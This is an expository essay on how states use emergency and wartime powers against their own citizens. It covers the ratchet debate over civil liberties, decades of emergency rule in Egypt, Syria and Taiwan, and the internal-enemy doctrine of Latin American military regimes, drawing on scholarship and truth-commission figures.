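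The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the ratchet account of civil liberties, most fully in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They point out that American governments have reversed many emergency measures. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus ended, as did the internment of Japanese Americans, for which Congress later apologized and paid compensation. If every war had permanently reduced liberty, Americans would have far less of it now than in 1800, but in many respects they have more.

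They also complain that ratchet theorists rarely explain why the movement should go only one way. Inertia protects liberties as well as powers. A precedent can also become a warning, as when the Supreme Court declared in 2018 that its 1944 decision upholding the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". A government may also keep a wartime policy because it proved useful, which is not in itself an abuse.

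Part of this disagreement is about whether to count prisoners or powers still on the books. The end of the Espionage Act prosecutions was a reversal by the first measure, but the section used against Debs survived. Posner and Vermeule are right that liberty does not fall a little further with each war. Higgs's argument is stronger for dormant powers, which take little effort to keep and which few people campaign to repeal. The mechanisms would be easier to test if their supporters made narrower predictions, for instance that powers with a dedicated agency last longer than those without one.

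### Emergencies and democratic decline

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney looked for lasting damage from states of emergency in 60 democracies, using data from 1974 to 2016. *Autocratization by Decree*, first published as a working paper in 2019, found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies declined in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would decline under an emergency.

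This result could arise because emergencies help leaders escape their usual limits, because leaders who already mean to weaken democracy are more likely to declare emergencies, or because a war or uprising causes both the declaration and the decline. Researchers can control statistically for a crisis they can measure, but a leader's intentions are much harder to observe. The study therefore supports treating a declaration as a warning sign, though it can't establish how much of the decline would have happened without one.

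Even if leaders' intentions explain much of the pattern, the legal power may still matter, because a leader can jail opponents more easily with a decree that courts will honour. Comparing leaders with similar aims under strict and loose emergency laws would help show how much the law matters. Some emergencies have also lasted for decades, as in Egypt, Syria and Taiwan, which gives leaders much more time to use emergency powers.

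### Methods that come home

A government can also acquire new means of control without declaring an emergency at home. In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that foreign interventions let a state try out methods its own citizens would resist, and that these methods later return, which they call the boomerang effect. Soldiers and officials come back with new skills and looser ideas of what is acceptable, then take jobs in domestic agencies or found new ones. Equipment comes back too, such as the armoured vehicles from Iraq and Afghanistan that went to American police departments.

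One of their main examples is the career of Ralph Van Deman, which the historian Alfred McCoy had traced in *Policing America's Empire* (2009). After the United States took the Philippines from Spain, Van Deman ran an army intelligence office in Manila that compiled cards on influential Filipinos and tracked resistance to American rule. In May 1917 he persuaded the War Department to create a military intelligence section, which he then headed. With the help of civilian volunteers, the section watched socialists, radical unions and other critics of the war at home, much the same people prosecutors were pursuing under the Espionage Act. After he retired in 1929, Van Deman kept private files on suspected subversives and shared them with the army and the FBI.

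Van Deman did similar work in the Philippines and the United States, which is stronger evidence of a connection than a resemblance between methods would be. It is less clear that surveillance at home depended on the Philippine experience. Van Deman had already worked in military intelligence in Washington before he went to Manila, and British officers advised him when he set up the new section in 1917. American employers had been paying private detectives to infiltrate unions since the 1870s. The United States might well have watched its dissenters during the First World War even if it had never governed the Philippines, though perhaps less efficiently.

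Coyne and Hall also chose cases in which a government did use a method at home after using it abroad. To learn how often that happens, a researcher would have to start with the methods a government used abroad and count how many it never used at home. Some would be useless there, and courts or voters would stop others. The argument is most convincing as an explanation of how a government that already wants to watch or coerce its citizens gets people with the skills to do it.

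## Decades of emergency rule in Egypt, Syria and Taiwan

Egypt, Syria and Taiwan each used wartime powers daily for decades. Syria's emergency lasted 48 years without a break. Egypt had several emergencies, the longest from 1981 to 2012. Taiwan spent 38 years under martial law, which gives soldiers powers that normally belong to civilian officials and courts. The Chinese Nationalist Party (Kuomintang, or KMT) retreated there in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists.

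| | Egypt | Syria | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Law 162 of 1958 | Decree 51 of 1962 | Temporary Provisions of 1948; martial law decree of 1949 |
| **In force** | 1967–80, 1981–2012, 2017–21, and shorter spells | 1963–2011 | Provisions 1948–91; martial law 1949–87 |
| **Enemy named** | Israel, later terrorists | Israel and militant groups | Chinese Communists |
| **Special courts** | State security courts | Military courts; Supreme State Security Court | Military courts |
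| **Leading agency** | State Security Investigations | State Security and several rival services | Taiwan Garrison Command |
| **Best figures** | 6,000–10,000 held without trial at most times in Mubarak's last years | Thousands disappeared; no reliable total | About 10,000 documented victims |

### One law for two countries

Egypt and Syria formed a single state from 1958 to 1961, and in September 1958 its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, issued Law 162, an emergency law for both. ICNL's English translation, *Resolution the President of the United Arab Republic on Law No. (162)*, shows how loose the law was. The president alone could declare an emergency, whether for war, internal disturbances, disasters or an epidemic. He had to state its cause, area and starting date, but not an end date.

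During a state of emergency, Egypt's president could order, even verbally, the detention of "suspected persons", the censorship of letters and newspapers, and the seizure of property. State security courts tried people who disobeyed, and the president could also send ordinary criminal cases to these courts. He appointed the judges, some of whom could be army officers. Defendants could not appeal, and no verdict was final until he approved it. If a court acquitted someone, he could cancel the verdict and order a second trial, but he had to accept a second acquittal.

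Syria left the union in 1961 and replaced the law with its own decree in December 1962. The decree set a stricter procedure for declaring an emergency, requiring two-thirds of the cabinet to agree and parliament to consider it at its next meeting. Within three months, army officers had seized power and ignored both requirements.

### Detention without trial in Egypt

Nasser's government declared an emergency in June 1967, when war broke out with Israel. The emergency lasted through another war in 1973 and a peace treaty in March 1979, until President Anwar Sadat ended it in May 1980. A law that year preserved part of the system by making state security courts permanent. Islamist militants assassinated Sadat on 6 October 1981, and the government declared a new emergency. Under his successor, Hosni Mubarak, parliament had to approve each extension, but the ruling party always held a large majority.

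Officials came to rely on emergency rule because it let them imprison people without proving anything. Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2010) describes how this worked.

1. The interior minister ordered someone's detention.
2. The detainee complained to an emergency court, which could order a release.
3. The minister could object, which sent the complaint to a second emergency court.
4. If the second court also ordered a release, the ministry had to free the detainee.
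5. The ministry often issued a new detention order instead, and the process began again.

Egypt detained people under emergency rule whose cases had nothing to do with the war of 1967 or the murder of Sadat. Mus'ad Abul Fagr, who campaigned for the rights of Bedouin in the Sinai desert, was still in detention in June 2010 despite obtaining 21 release orders. So was Adel Salim, whom a court had acquitted of smuggling migrants in 2007. The ministry held a blogger, Hany Nazeer, after he linked to a book that some people in his village thought insulted Islam, and claimed it was protecting his life.

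The Egyptian government would not publish a list of detainees. Amnesty International's *Time for Justice* (2011) records that officials repeatedly put the number below 800, while human rights organizations estimated 6,000 to 10,000 for most of the preceding few years. In March 2011, a month after Mubarak fell, a new interior minister announced that 1,659 detainees had left prison since early February. That is more than twice the number officials had given, although it doesn't confirm the higher estimates.

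Mubarak promised in 2005 to end the emergency, but then made this conditional on a new anti-terrorism law. In 2007 he had the constitution amended so that measures against terrorism could override its protections against arbitrary arrest, searches without a warrant and phone tapping. His government announced in May 2010 that it would use emergency powers only against terrorism and drug trafficking, but Egyptian law defined terrorism broadly enough to include "any threat or intimidation" meant to disturb the peace.

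The army council that replaced Mubarak kept the emergency in force and sent almost 12,000 civilians to military courts in its first seven months. The emergency expired on 31 May 2012.

### An emergency that began with a coup

The Ba'th Party and its military allies took power in Syria on 8 March 1963 and declared a state of emergency that day, under Military Order No. 2 according to Legal Agenda. Amnesty International (2011) says the government never submitted the declaration to Syria's parliament and, as far as Amnesty knew, never gave the United Nations the notice that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires.

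Later governments justified the emergency by citing the state of war with Israel and the danger from militant groups, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest continuous state of martial law*. They also supplemented the emergency with new decrees and a special court. A 1965 decree made it a crime to oppose "the aims of the revolution". In 1968 the government created the Supreme State Security Court to try political cases, and defendants could not appeal its rulings. A 1969 decree protected State Security officers from prosecution for offences committed on duty, and a 2008 decree extended this immunity to ordinary police.

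Syria set up field military courts in 1967, the year of the war with Israel, to try crimes committed in wartime or during military operations. A 1980 amendment let them also hear cases arising from internal disturbances, while the government was fighting an armed Islamist revolt. Thousands of people, mostly Islamists, disappeared in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 1982 the army destroyed much of the city of Hama, killing at least 10,000 people by most estimates. Amnesty International later concluded that between September 2011 and December 2015 the authorities hanged 5,000 to 13,000 people at Saydnaya prison, after field court hearings that usually lasted between one and three minutes.

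President Bashar al-Assad ended the emergency on 21 April 2011, a month into mass protests. He abolished the Supreme State Security Court the same day, but Human Rights Watch (2011) notes that another decree that day let security forces hold some suspects longer before taking them to court. Security forces shot dead dozens of protesters the next day.

In July 2012 Assad signed a counterterrorism law and created a court to apply it that was exempt from ordinary trial procedure. Prosecutors charged Mazen Darwish, who ran a press freedom group, with publicizing terrorist acts because the group had published human rights reports. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, estimated in 2020 that the court had handled about 91,000 cases. Terrorist groups did fight in Syria's civil war, but the court's definition of terrorism also covered peaceful criticism.

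### Taiwan's wartime constitution

The Republic of China adopted a constitution in 1947 and began suspending parts of it the following year. The Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of Communist Rebellion let the president take emergency measures without the approval the constitution required. The National Assembly, which had passed the provisions, was supposed to decide by the end of 1950 whether to keep them. By then the Communists controlled mainland China. The Assembly did not meet until 1954, when it left the provisions in force.

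A 1960 amendment exempted the president from the two-term limit, and Chiang Kai-shek stayed in office until he died in 1975. Most legislators also kept their seats for decades, because the government claimed it could not replace them until it recovered the mainland provinces that had elected them. The government therefore used the foreign enemy to justify postponing national elections as well as arresting spies.

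Martial law took effect on Taiwan on 20 May 1949 and put civilians under military courts. It also let the army ban strikes and religious activities, according to the *Encyclopedia of Transitional Justice*. The encyclopedia describes the Taiwan Garrison Command, which arrested suspects and censored publications, as the most feared agency of the period. Taiwan News reports that the state also had a large network of informants on university campuses.

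Chiang was the supreme military commander and could review every military court's verdicts, including in civilian cases, according to findings by Taiwan's Transitional Justice Commission (Taipei Times, 2020). A government database lists him as presiding over 3,195 cases, more than any other official (Taipei Times, 2020). He approved or changed verdicts rather than sitting in court, and he sometimes replaced prison terms with death sentences. Under Egypt's 1958 law, the president could reduce a sentence or order a retrial but could not impose a heavier sentence himself.

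Taiwan has much better records of its victims than Egypt or Syria. *First lot of White Terror dossiers now available to the public* (2018), from Taiwan's Ministry of Culture, counts 10,067 compensation files. Researchers have traced records of only about 1,000 executions, though many accounts repeat older estimates of 140,000 people imprisoned and 3,000 to 4,000 executed. The true number of executions may be higher than the records show, since some families never applied for compensation and some files are missing.

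### What the dates show about the stated reasons

If a foreign danger is the reason for an emergency, the emergency should begin when the danger appears and end, or at least shrink, once it passes. Syria's emergency did not follow this pattern. The officers declared it on the day of their coup, four years before the next war with Israel. It continued unchanged after a 1974 agreement separated the two armies, even though their shared front was mostly quiet until 2011. Israel remained a real danger, since it still occupied Syrian land and the two armies fought in Lebanon in 1982, but that danger does not explain why a court for political offences had to sit for more than 40 years.

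Egypt's first emergency followed the foreign threat fairly closely. It began with a war and ended fourteen months after the peace treaty. The second emergency began after the peace and was justified by terrorism inside Egypt. That danger was also real, since Islamist militants waged an insurgency in the 1990s that killed more than 1,000 people. Their largest group declared a ceasefire in 1997, and after a massacre of tourists at Luxor that November, Egypt had several years without a major attack. Parliament still renewed the emergency during this lull, in 2000 and 2003.

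Taiwan is the opposite case. Martial law began while the KMT was losing a civil war, and Communist troops landed on the island of Kinmen five months later. When the government lifted martial law on 15 July 1987, Beijing still claimed Taiwan and had not ruled out taking it by force. The military danger had eased in some ways, because China had stopped shelling Kinmen in 1979, but Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States had lapsed in 1980. Taiwan did not bring martial law back when China fired missiles into the sea nearby in 1995 and 1996, and it held its first direct presidential election.

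Taiwan therefore disproves any general claim that a country facing an enemy like Beijing needs martial law. It also fits poorly with Gibler's theory that threats to territory centralize power, since Beijing claimed all of Taiwan's territory the whole time Taiwan was becoming a democracy.

The dates do not show what officials believed. A government may keep a state of emergency out of habit, because it fears that attacks will resume, or to protect itself from its opponents. It can also argue that its emergency powers kept the country quiet, which is hard to disprove. How officials used those powers is better evidence. Surveillance might still be needed during a lull in terrorism, but the threat of terrorism does not explain detaining a man for linking to a book.

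### How real Taiwan's threat was

Defenders of martial law on Taiwan have a strong case for its first years. The Communist Party had an underground organization on the island, and one of its agents, General Wu Shih, was a deputy chief of the general staff. The government executed him in June 1950. An invasion seemed likely that summer, until the Korean War began and President Truman sent American warships into the Taiwan Strait. The ships probably did more to prevent an invasion than the military courts, but breaking up the underground would have deprived an invading army of help.

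The Diplomat (2016) divides the repression in Taiwan into two phases. In the 1940s and 1950s the state targeted Communist Party members and sympathizers, and most of the people it imprisoned or executed were punished before the 1960s. From the 1960s it executed fewer people but continued to restrict political life. In 1960 a military court sentenced Lei Chen, a magazine publisher who was helping to found an opposition party, to ten years in prison. After a human rights rally in Kaohsiung turned violent in December 1979, a military court sentenced eight opposition leaders to terms ranging from twelve years to life.

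The victims' backgrounds partly support this account. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2020) reports that about 4,300 of the people prosecuted were mainlanders, who had recently come from China, and about 5,500 were Taiwanese. Mainlanders were only around an eighth of the population, so the authorities prosecuted them at a much higher rate, as one would expect if the government feared Communist agents among the refugees. But Chiang also had rivals among the mainlanders, including Lei Chen.

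Kinmen and Matsu, small islands within sight of the Chinese coast, stayed under martial law until November 1992, five years after it ended on Taiwan itself. If the government had wanted martial law only to control the population, it would have had less reason to keep it longest on two sparsely populated islands, so martial law seems to have had a real military purpose there.

### Why Taiwan gave up martial law

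Opposition activists founded the Democratic Progressive Party on 28 September 1986, although it was illegal under martial law. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, had the authorities leave them alone. Nine days later he told Katharine Graham, who chaired the Washington Post Company, that he would lift martial law. One explanation emphasizes pressure from the opposition, and another emphasizes Chiang's own choice. The two are fairly compatible, because the activists forced him to decide how to respond but could not have stopped the Garrison Command from arresting them.

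American pressure also contributed to reform in Taiwan. In October 1984, gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence chief murdered Henry Liu, a Chinese-American writer, at his home in California. Members of Congress demanded change from Taiwan, which relied on the United States for weapons. Yet Mubarak's Egypt also relied on American military aid, which continued through 30 years of emergency rule. Taiwan may have been easier to influence because the United States had switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, which gave Taiwan a reason to become more democratic to distinguish itself from its Communist enemy.

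*The Strength to Concede* (2013), by the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, offers another explanation, which is that an authoritarian party can accept democracy while it is still strong if it expects to win elections and survive. The KMT had overseen decades of economic growth and had experience winning local elections. It won the presidency in 1996 and held it until 2000. Syria's rulers had no comparable reason for confidence, since many of them belonged to a religious minority and the security services had killed thousands of their opponents. Of the explanations for Taiwan's exit, this one best accounts for the difference between the three countries, although a strong party is easier to recognize after it has won.

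The KMT gave up its powers in stages. A National Security Act that took effect on the day martial law ended stopped military trials for most civilians, but barred people already convicted by military courts from appealing to ordinary courts. President Lee Teng-hui ended the Temporary Provisions on 1 May 1991, a year after students held large protests demanding it. The legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s had retired by the end of that year. In 1992 the government abolished the Garrison Command, and the legislature stopped treating peaceful advocacy of Taiwanese independence as sedition.

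### Emergency powers without an emergency

Egypt has since made many of its emergency powers permanent. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi led the removal of the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013 and became president himself in 2014. He declared a nationwide emergency in April 2017, after bombings at two churches killed dozens of people. Egypt's constitution limits an emergency to three months with one renewal, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2021), Sisi extended it every three months until October 2021, with parliament's approval each time. The government avoided the limit by letting an emergency lapse briefly before declaring another.

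By then the president had less need of emergency powers. A 2015 counterterrorism law already allowed him to take "any appropriate measures to preserve security and public order", including curfews and evacuations. Parliament passed further amendments a week after he announced the end of the emergency. According to Human Rights Watch's *Update to News Release Published on October 26, 2021* (2021), one of them made permanent a 2014 law that let military courts try civilians in cases involving protests and attacks on infrastructure. The authorities had already used that law to send thousands of civilians to military trials.

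The emergency courts also kept the cases they already had, as Law 162 allowed. In December 2021, two months after the emergency ended, one of them sentenced the activist Alaa Abd el-Fattah to five years in prison over a social media post. Sisi pardoned him in September 2025.

Egyptian prosecutors now do much of what the interior minister used to do with detention orders. In the cases Amnesty International studied, people whom a special security prosecution office released without trial had spent an average of 345 days in detention. If a court orders a release, prosecutors can open a new case against the same person. This practice, which EuroMed Rights (2025) calls "rotation", works much like Mubarak's repeated detention orders.

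A new criminal procedure code would limit detention before and during trial to four months for minor offences, 12 months for serious ones and 18 months where the penalty is death or life imprisonment, according to Sada El-Balad's *قانون الإجراءات الجنائية الجديد*. It was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but the day before, Sisi signed a law postponing it for a year. The official reason, according to Elmogaz's *السيسي يصدق على تأجيل تطبيق قانون الإجراءات الجنائية إلى أكتوبر 2027* (2026), is that courts need time to install electronic systems and train staff. Even when the limits apply, prosecutors may be able to restart the detention period by opening a new case.

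Syria's break with the past was more abrupt. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, dissolved the old security agencies. An interim constitution of March 2025, meant to last five years, provided for abolishing exceptional laws and cancelling the effects of the counterterrorism court's unjust judgments. It also allows the president to declare an emergency for up to three months if he consults the speaker of parliament and gets the approval of a national security council, whose members he appoints. He needs parliament's approval only to extend the emergency, and he appoints a third of its members. These rules are stricter than the 1958 law but still allow him to start an emergency without the agreement of anyone independent of him.

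That same month, fighters, including members of the new government's forces, took part in massacres on Syria's coast. A UN commission estimated that about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. Armed men can commit such killings without an emergency decree, and repealing emergency laws does not by itself give a government control of its forces.

### Taiwan's argument over military trials

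Taiwan ended peacetime military trials for its soldiers in August 2013. A conscript, Hung Chung-chiu, had died after being punished with forced exercise, and huge crowds protested because they did not trust the army to investigate itself. President Lai Ching-te proposed restoring these trials in March 2025, in a speech that described China as a "foreign hostile force". Under his proposal, military judges would try serving personnel accused of military offences such as aiding the enemy or leaking secrets.

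The danger he cited is real. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 64 people charged with spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022, and 43 of them were serving or retired military personnel. Supporters argue that military judges understand military secrets and discipline better, and that civilian courts have given spies light sentences. Opponents recall Hung's death and the martial law period, when a commander could influence the judges who served under him. The legislature could address the complaint about light sentences without creating a new court, by raising the penalties civilian judges impose.

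Lai's proposal is much narrower than martial law. Taiwan's constitution forbids military trials of civilians, and retired officers would stay under civilian courts. The constitutional court ruled in 1997 that soldiers sentenced to prison must be able to appeal to a civilian court. But the change would be permanent and would not require a declared emergency, so its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined the offences.

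Some of those definitions may become broader. *Cabinet's priority is to pass security bills* (Chen, 2026) describes draft amendments under which serving personnel who express loyalty to the enemy, in speech or otherwise, would face one to seven years in prison. Civilians who publicly advocate war against Taiwan would face a fine of up to NT$1 million, about US$31,000. If military trials returned and the speech offence became law, officers could judge soldiers for what they had said about China.

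In March 2026 the amendments were awaiting review in the legislature, where Lai's party has no majority. Unlike Chiang Kai-shek, who could rely on a legislature whose members never faced re-election, Lai has to persuade opponents who may one day control the same courts. Legislators also still could not agree on a law about transitional justice for the martial law period, Taiwan's culture minister said in 2026, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Remembers the White Terror, Martial Law*.

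## The internal enemy in Latin American national security doctrine

The military governments that ruled Brazil, Argentina and Chile between the 1960s and the 1980s named international communism as their main enemy. They looked for that enemy among their own people and didn't expect a Soviet army to land. Under *national security doctrine*, officers treated some citizens as an *internal enemy*, part of a hostile foreign force, and made defeating them one of the army's main tasks.

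### How the front moved inside the country

The doctrine started from the reasonable observation that a direct war between the two nuclear-armed sides in the Cold War could destroy them both. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to expand by other means, and officers concluded that it would use *subversion*, meaning the weakening of a society from within through propaganda, strikes and guerrilla war. On this view, the fight was inside the country, so the army had to concern itself with union elections and school lessons.

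Pion-Berlin and Lopez (1989), in *Of Victims and Executioners*, identify two principles in the statements of Argentina's generals. The first was that the war was permanent, even in quiet periods, because enemies defeated on the battlefield would disguise themselves as ordinary citizens and prepare for the next phase. The second was that politics should follow the rules of combat. Anyone who was not loyal to the military government was an enemy whom the state had to eliminate rather than win over.

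A general who held both beliefs could treat a bombing as proof of an enemy attack and a month without bombings as proof that the enemy was hiding. The definition of the enemy was also very loose. General Jorge Videla, who ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1981, described a subversive as "anyone who opposes the Argentine way of life".

### Where officers learned it

Brazil's Escola Superior de Guerra, a war college that opened in 1949, taught much of this a decade before the Cuban revolution. It enrolled businessmen and senior officials alongside officers. One of its teachers, Golbery do Couto e Silva, argued in the 1950s that modern war was total, involving a country's economy and politics as much as its army. He also argued that communists would attack Latin America indirectly. After the armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964, Golbery founded the new government's intelligence service.

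French officers supplied a method for fighting an internal enemy. After France lost Indochina in 1954, some of them concluded that the Vietnamese communists had won by controlling the population. In 1957, French paratroopers with police powers divided Algiers into sectors, tortured suspects for names and used the names to make more arrests. French instructors began teaching at Argentina's war college that same year, and the Argentine army later divided Argentina into zones in a similar way.

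The United States helped spread the doctrine. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration made internal security the main purpose of its military aid to the region. Watts writes in *Whose Professionalism?* that American trainers in effect wanted Latin American armies to do police work. But Brazilian and Argentine officers were already studying subversion in the 1950s, so they did not simply take the idea from Kennedy's advisers. American influence did start earlier in Brazil, where the founders of the war college had copied an American one.

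### The new professionalism

Many Americans expected training to keep Latin American soldiers out of politics. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that professional officers are too absorbed in the specialized work of war to want to govern. Alfred Stepan replied in 1973 that this depends on the kind of war they train for. He called professionalism centered on internal warfare the "new professionalism."

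| | Old professionalism | New professionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Defence against foreign armies | Internal security |
| Skills | Military skills, remote from politics | Military and political skills that depend on each other |
| Scope | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Effect on officers | Keeps them politically neutral | Draws them into politics |
| Effect on government | Supports civilian control | Expands the army's political role |

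An officer who believes that landlessness creates guerrillas will study land ownership, and may come to think he understands it better than the ministers do. According to *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military* (1979), Stepan compared the missions and conduct of Brazil's army in the 1960s with Huntington's model and found large differences. He concluded that the differences had to reflect another definition of the profession, not just lapses from the old one. Desch later made the related argument that internal missions weaken civilian control.

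Stepan's theory helps explain why Latin American armies stayed in power, but not why they seized it, since they had been doing that for a century before anyone taught internal warfare. Brazil's army had removed presidents before 1964 and handed power back to civilians fairly quickly, but after the 1964 coup it governed for 21 years.

### From doctrine to orders

Four years after the coup, Brazil still had a working legislature. In September 1968 a young deputy, Márcio Moreira Alves, attacked the army in a speech that infuriated officers (Magalhães, 2018). On 12 December the Chamber of Deputies refused to let the government prosecute him. The next day President Artur da Costa e Silva, a marshal, issued Institutional Act No. 5.

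In the preamble to *Ato Institucional nº 5* (Presidência da República, 1968), Brazil's president blamed "subversive processes and revolutionary war" and complained that opponents were using the country's laws to fight the regime. He named no foreign state. The act let him close Congress and legislate in its place, take over state governments, dismiss judges and strip any citizen of political rights for ten years. It also suspended habeas corpus for political crimes, barred the courts from reviewing any action taken under it, and had no end date.

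The act even weakened a possible check from within the military. The president could now force officers into retirement, which allowed the government to remove those who still defended the constitution, the historian Carlos Fico told Brasil de Fato. A constitutional amendment repealed the act from 1 January 1979 but kept its past effects out of the courts, according to Costa and Corrêa (2019) in *Boletim Dezembro*.

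An elected government first gave Argentina's army this task. President Isabel Perón's secret *Decreto S 261/1975* of 5 February 1975 ordered the army to "neutralize and/or annihilate" the activities of subversives in Tucumán, a northern province where a Marxist guerrilla group was operating. On 6 October the acting president, Ítalo Luder, extended the order to the whole country in *Decreto 2.772/75*. Under *Decreto 2.771/75*, the provinces were to sign agreements putting their police and prison staff under the national Defence Council's operational control.

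Luder later testified that "annihilate" had meant ending the guerrillas' ability to fight, not killing prisoners. The wording partly supports him, since both decrees refer to annihilating subversives' activities rather than subversives. But he had given the order to an army that was already torturing and killing captives in Tucumán. In March 1976 the commanders of the army, navy and air force removed Isabel Perón and formed a junta. Their forces abducted thousands of people, held them in secret camps, killed most of them and denied knowing anything about them. Argentines call these victims the *desaparecidos*, or disappeared.

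Chile's junta obtained wartime powers more directly. On 12 September 1973, the day after it overthrew President Salvador Allende, it decreed that the country's state of siege should count as a "state or time of war". Chile was not at war, but the decree allowed military courts to try civilians under wartime rules and sentence them to death. The junta justified the coup partly by publishing Plan Z, supposedly a left-wing plot to murder officers and opposition politicians. Chile's political crisis was real, but no credible evidence of such a plot has emerged, and it seems to have been invented.

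### Operation Condor

In November 1975 the head of Chile's secret police, Manuel Contreras, invited his counterparts from Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay to Santiago. They founded Operation Condor, a system for hunting one another's exiles, and Brazil joined the following year. The services shared files, handed over prisoners and let foreign agents seize people on their territory. Condor's planners also wanted to send teams to kill opponents outside South America. In September 1976 Chilean agents murdered Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, with a car bomb in Washington.

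The researcher Francesca Lessa has identified at least 805 victims of cross-border repression in South America between 1969 and 1981. Her figure includes survivors and people these governments pursued before Condor existed.

Argentina and Chile came close to war in December 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel. For the previous three years, their security services had helped each other catch dissidents, including Chileans in Argentina. If Argentine officers had been concerned mainly with foreign invasion, they would have seen opponents of Chile's government as possible allies. Instead they handed such people over, which suggests that the internal enemy had largely displaced the foreign one in their thinking.

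### What the truth commissions counted

After the dictatorships ended, official commissions in each country collected testimony and records. Their totals cover different harms.

| Commission | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1984 | 8,960 | People who were still missing |
| Chile, 1991 | 2,279 | People killed or disappeared in 1973–90, including 164 who died in political violence such as gun battles |
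| Chile, 2004 and 2011 | About 38,000 | Survivors of political imprisonment or torture |
| Brazil, 2014 | 434 | Named people killed or disappeared for political reasons in 1946–88 |

Argentina's commission knew its list was incomplete, because some families had been too frightened to report a disappearance. Human rights groups there use a figure of 30,000, while Pion-Berlin and Lopez estimated 15,000 killed or missing. A later Chilean body raised the 1991 total to about 3,200. Brazil's commission estimated that at least 8,350 indigenous people had died because of government action or neglect, but did not include them in its total of 434.

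Even with these gaps, the contrast between Argentina and Brazil is too large for a shared doctrine to explain by itself. Brazil had about four times as many people, and its officers had studied much the same doctrine for longer, but its commission counted about a twentieth as many victims. Brazil's government tried thousands of opponents in military courts, which convicted many on weak evidence but also acquitted many. Argentina's junta mostly avoided trials and, as far as Pion-Berlin and Lopez could tell, never formally charged the people it made disappear.

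### Officers who chose land reform

Peru is harder to reconcile with the claim that the doctrine caused the killing. Its officers also studied subversion at the Centro de Altos Estudios Militares, and many attended American military schools. In 1965 the army defeated several small guerrilla groups in a few months. Many officers concluded that more guerrillas would appear as long as a few families owned most of the good land.

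General Juan Velasco Alvarado took power in October 1968. His government nationalized an American-owned oil company within a week and began breaking up the great estates the next year. It also deported opponents, seized newspapers and held no elections, but it ran no system of secret camps and did not kill thousands of people.

Stepan studied Peru alongside Brazil because officers in both armies had come to believe, through the new professionalism, that they should govern. How an army used power depended more on what its generals thought caused subversion. Peru's generals blamed landlords. Argentina's generals blamed agitators, an explanation that, unlike the Peruvians', identified people to eliminate.

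Peru's army later killed on a large scale. In 2003 a truth commission estimated that 69,280 people had died between 1980 and 2000 in the war with Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. The commission held Shining Path responsible for 54 per cent of the deaths reported to it, and state forces and their allies for most of the rest. Much of the killing took place under elected presidents. A large insurgency may therefore contribute more to mass killing than the doctrine or military rule does. That would not explain Argentina, where most of the killing happened after the army had broken the guerrillas' main units.

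### Who disappeared in Argentina

Pion-Berlin and Lopez tried to work out the generals' motives from their words and their victims. They first counted terms in speeches, interviews and a few secret directives. Of 239 references to strategy, 101 were to coercion, 35 were to non-coercive methods, and the rest were unclear. Their results on how the generals described the conflict are less reliable. They write that "war" made up nearly two-thirds of the references, but their table shows 54 out of 57, or about 95 per cent.

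They then used a list of about 5,500 disappeared people from the Permanent Assembly for Human Rights, an Argentine organization, and could identify a job or union for 2,078 of them. They used a statistical model to test whether the number of people who disappeared each month was related to the size of their union, its industry, its political importance and whether the army had taken it over. The model also included earlier disappearances, to allow for repression that continued from before.

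Larger unions lost significantly more members. So did unions in education, which fits Videla's remark that a terrorist could also be someone who "spreads ideas". In the analysis of individual unions, the teachers' union had the largest coefficient, at 3.40, compared with 1.84 for the larger metalworkers' union. A union's political importance made no significant difference. The strongest predictor was earlier repression, which the researchers took as a sign that terror had become routine.

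Pion-Berlin and Lopez concluded that security doctrine and free-market economics together shaped the junta's choice of victims. Security doctrine permitted unlimited force against enemies of the state, but defined them too vaguely to identify them. The junta's free-market beliefs led it to treat organized labour as an enemy, because it blamed organized labour for inflation and decline. If security doctrine had been the only influence, they argued, everyone the regime considered disloyal should have faced the same risk.

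The finding on union size is weaker than it looks because the model counts victims rather than the share of members who became victims. A union with twice as many members would lose twice as many even if soldiers chose people at random. This problem does not affect the result for teachers, who lost more people than a larger union did. Pion-Berlin and Lopez also point out that blue-collar workers made up 30 per cent of the disappeared, while organized workers were only 13 per cent of the population. But the population includes children and pensioners, whom the army rarely took, so this comparison exaggerates how heavily the army targeted labour.

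They also had no information about the victims' politics, so their data cannot support their claim that most had never engaged in any political activity. A metalworker might have disappeared because he belonged to a big union, had led a strike, or had helped a guerrilla group. The reason matters for judging whether the generals believed their doctrine or used it as a pretext for breaking the unions.

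In a secret 1977 directive, Videla ordered his forces to detect and destroy subversive organizations, particularly in industry and education. Officers who wanted the doctrine only as a public excuse would have had less need for its language in secret documents, so they may well have believed it. Even if their belief was sincere, it was also convenient, because it let them treat a wage claim as an act of war. The doctrine seems to have done more to remove limits on violence than to determine who the victims were or how many there would be.

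### How much of a threat the guerrillas posed

Argentina's guerrillas killed hundreds of people in the 1970s. On 5 October 1975, the day before Luder extended the army's orders to the whole country, the Montoneros guerrillas attacked an infantry regiment in the northern city of Formosa and killed about a dozen soldiers. Cuba had trained some guerrillas, so the claim of a foreign connection also had some basis. *Memorias de guerra. Operativo Independencia* (Izaguirre, 2004) describes the Tucumán campaign as a legal operation supported by most political leaders and even by a significant part of the working class.

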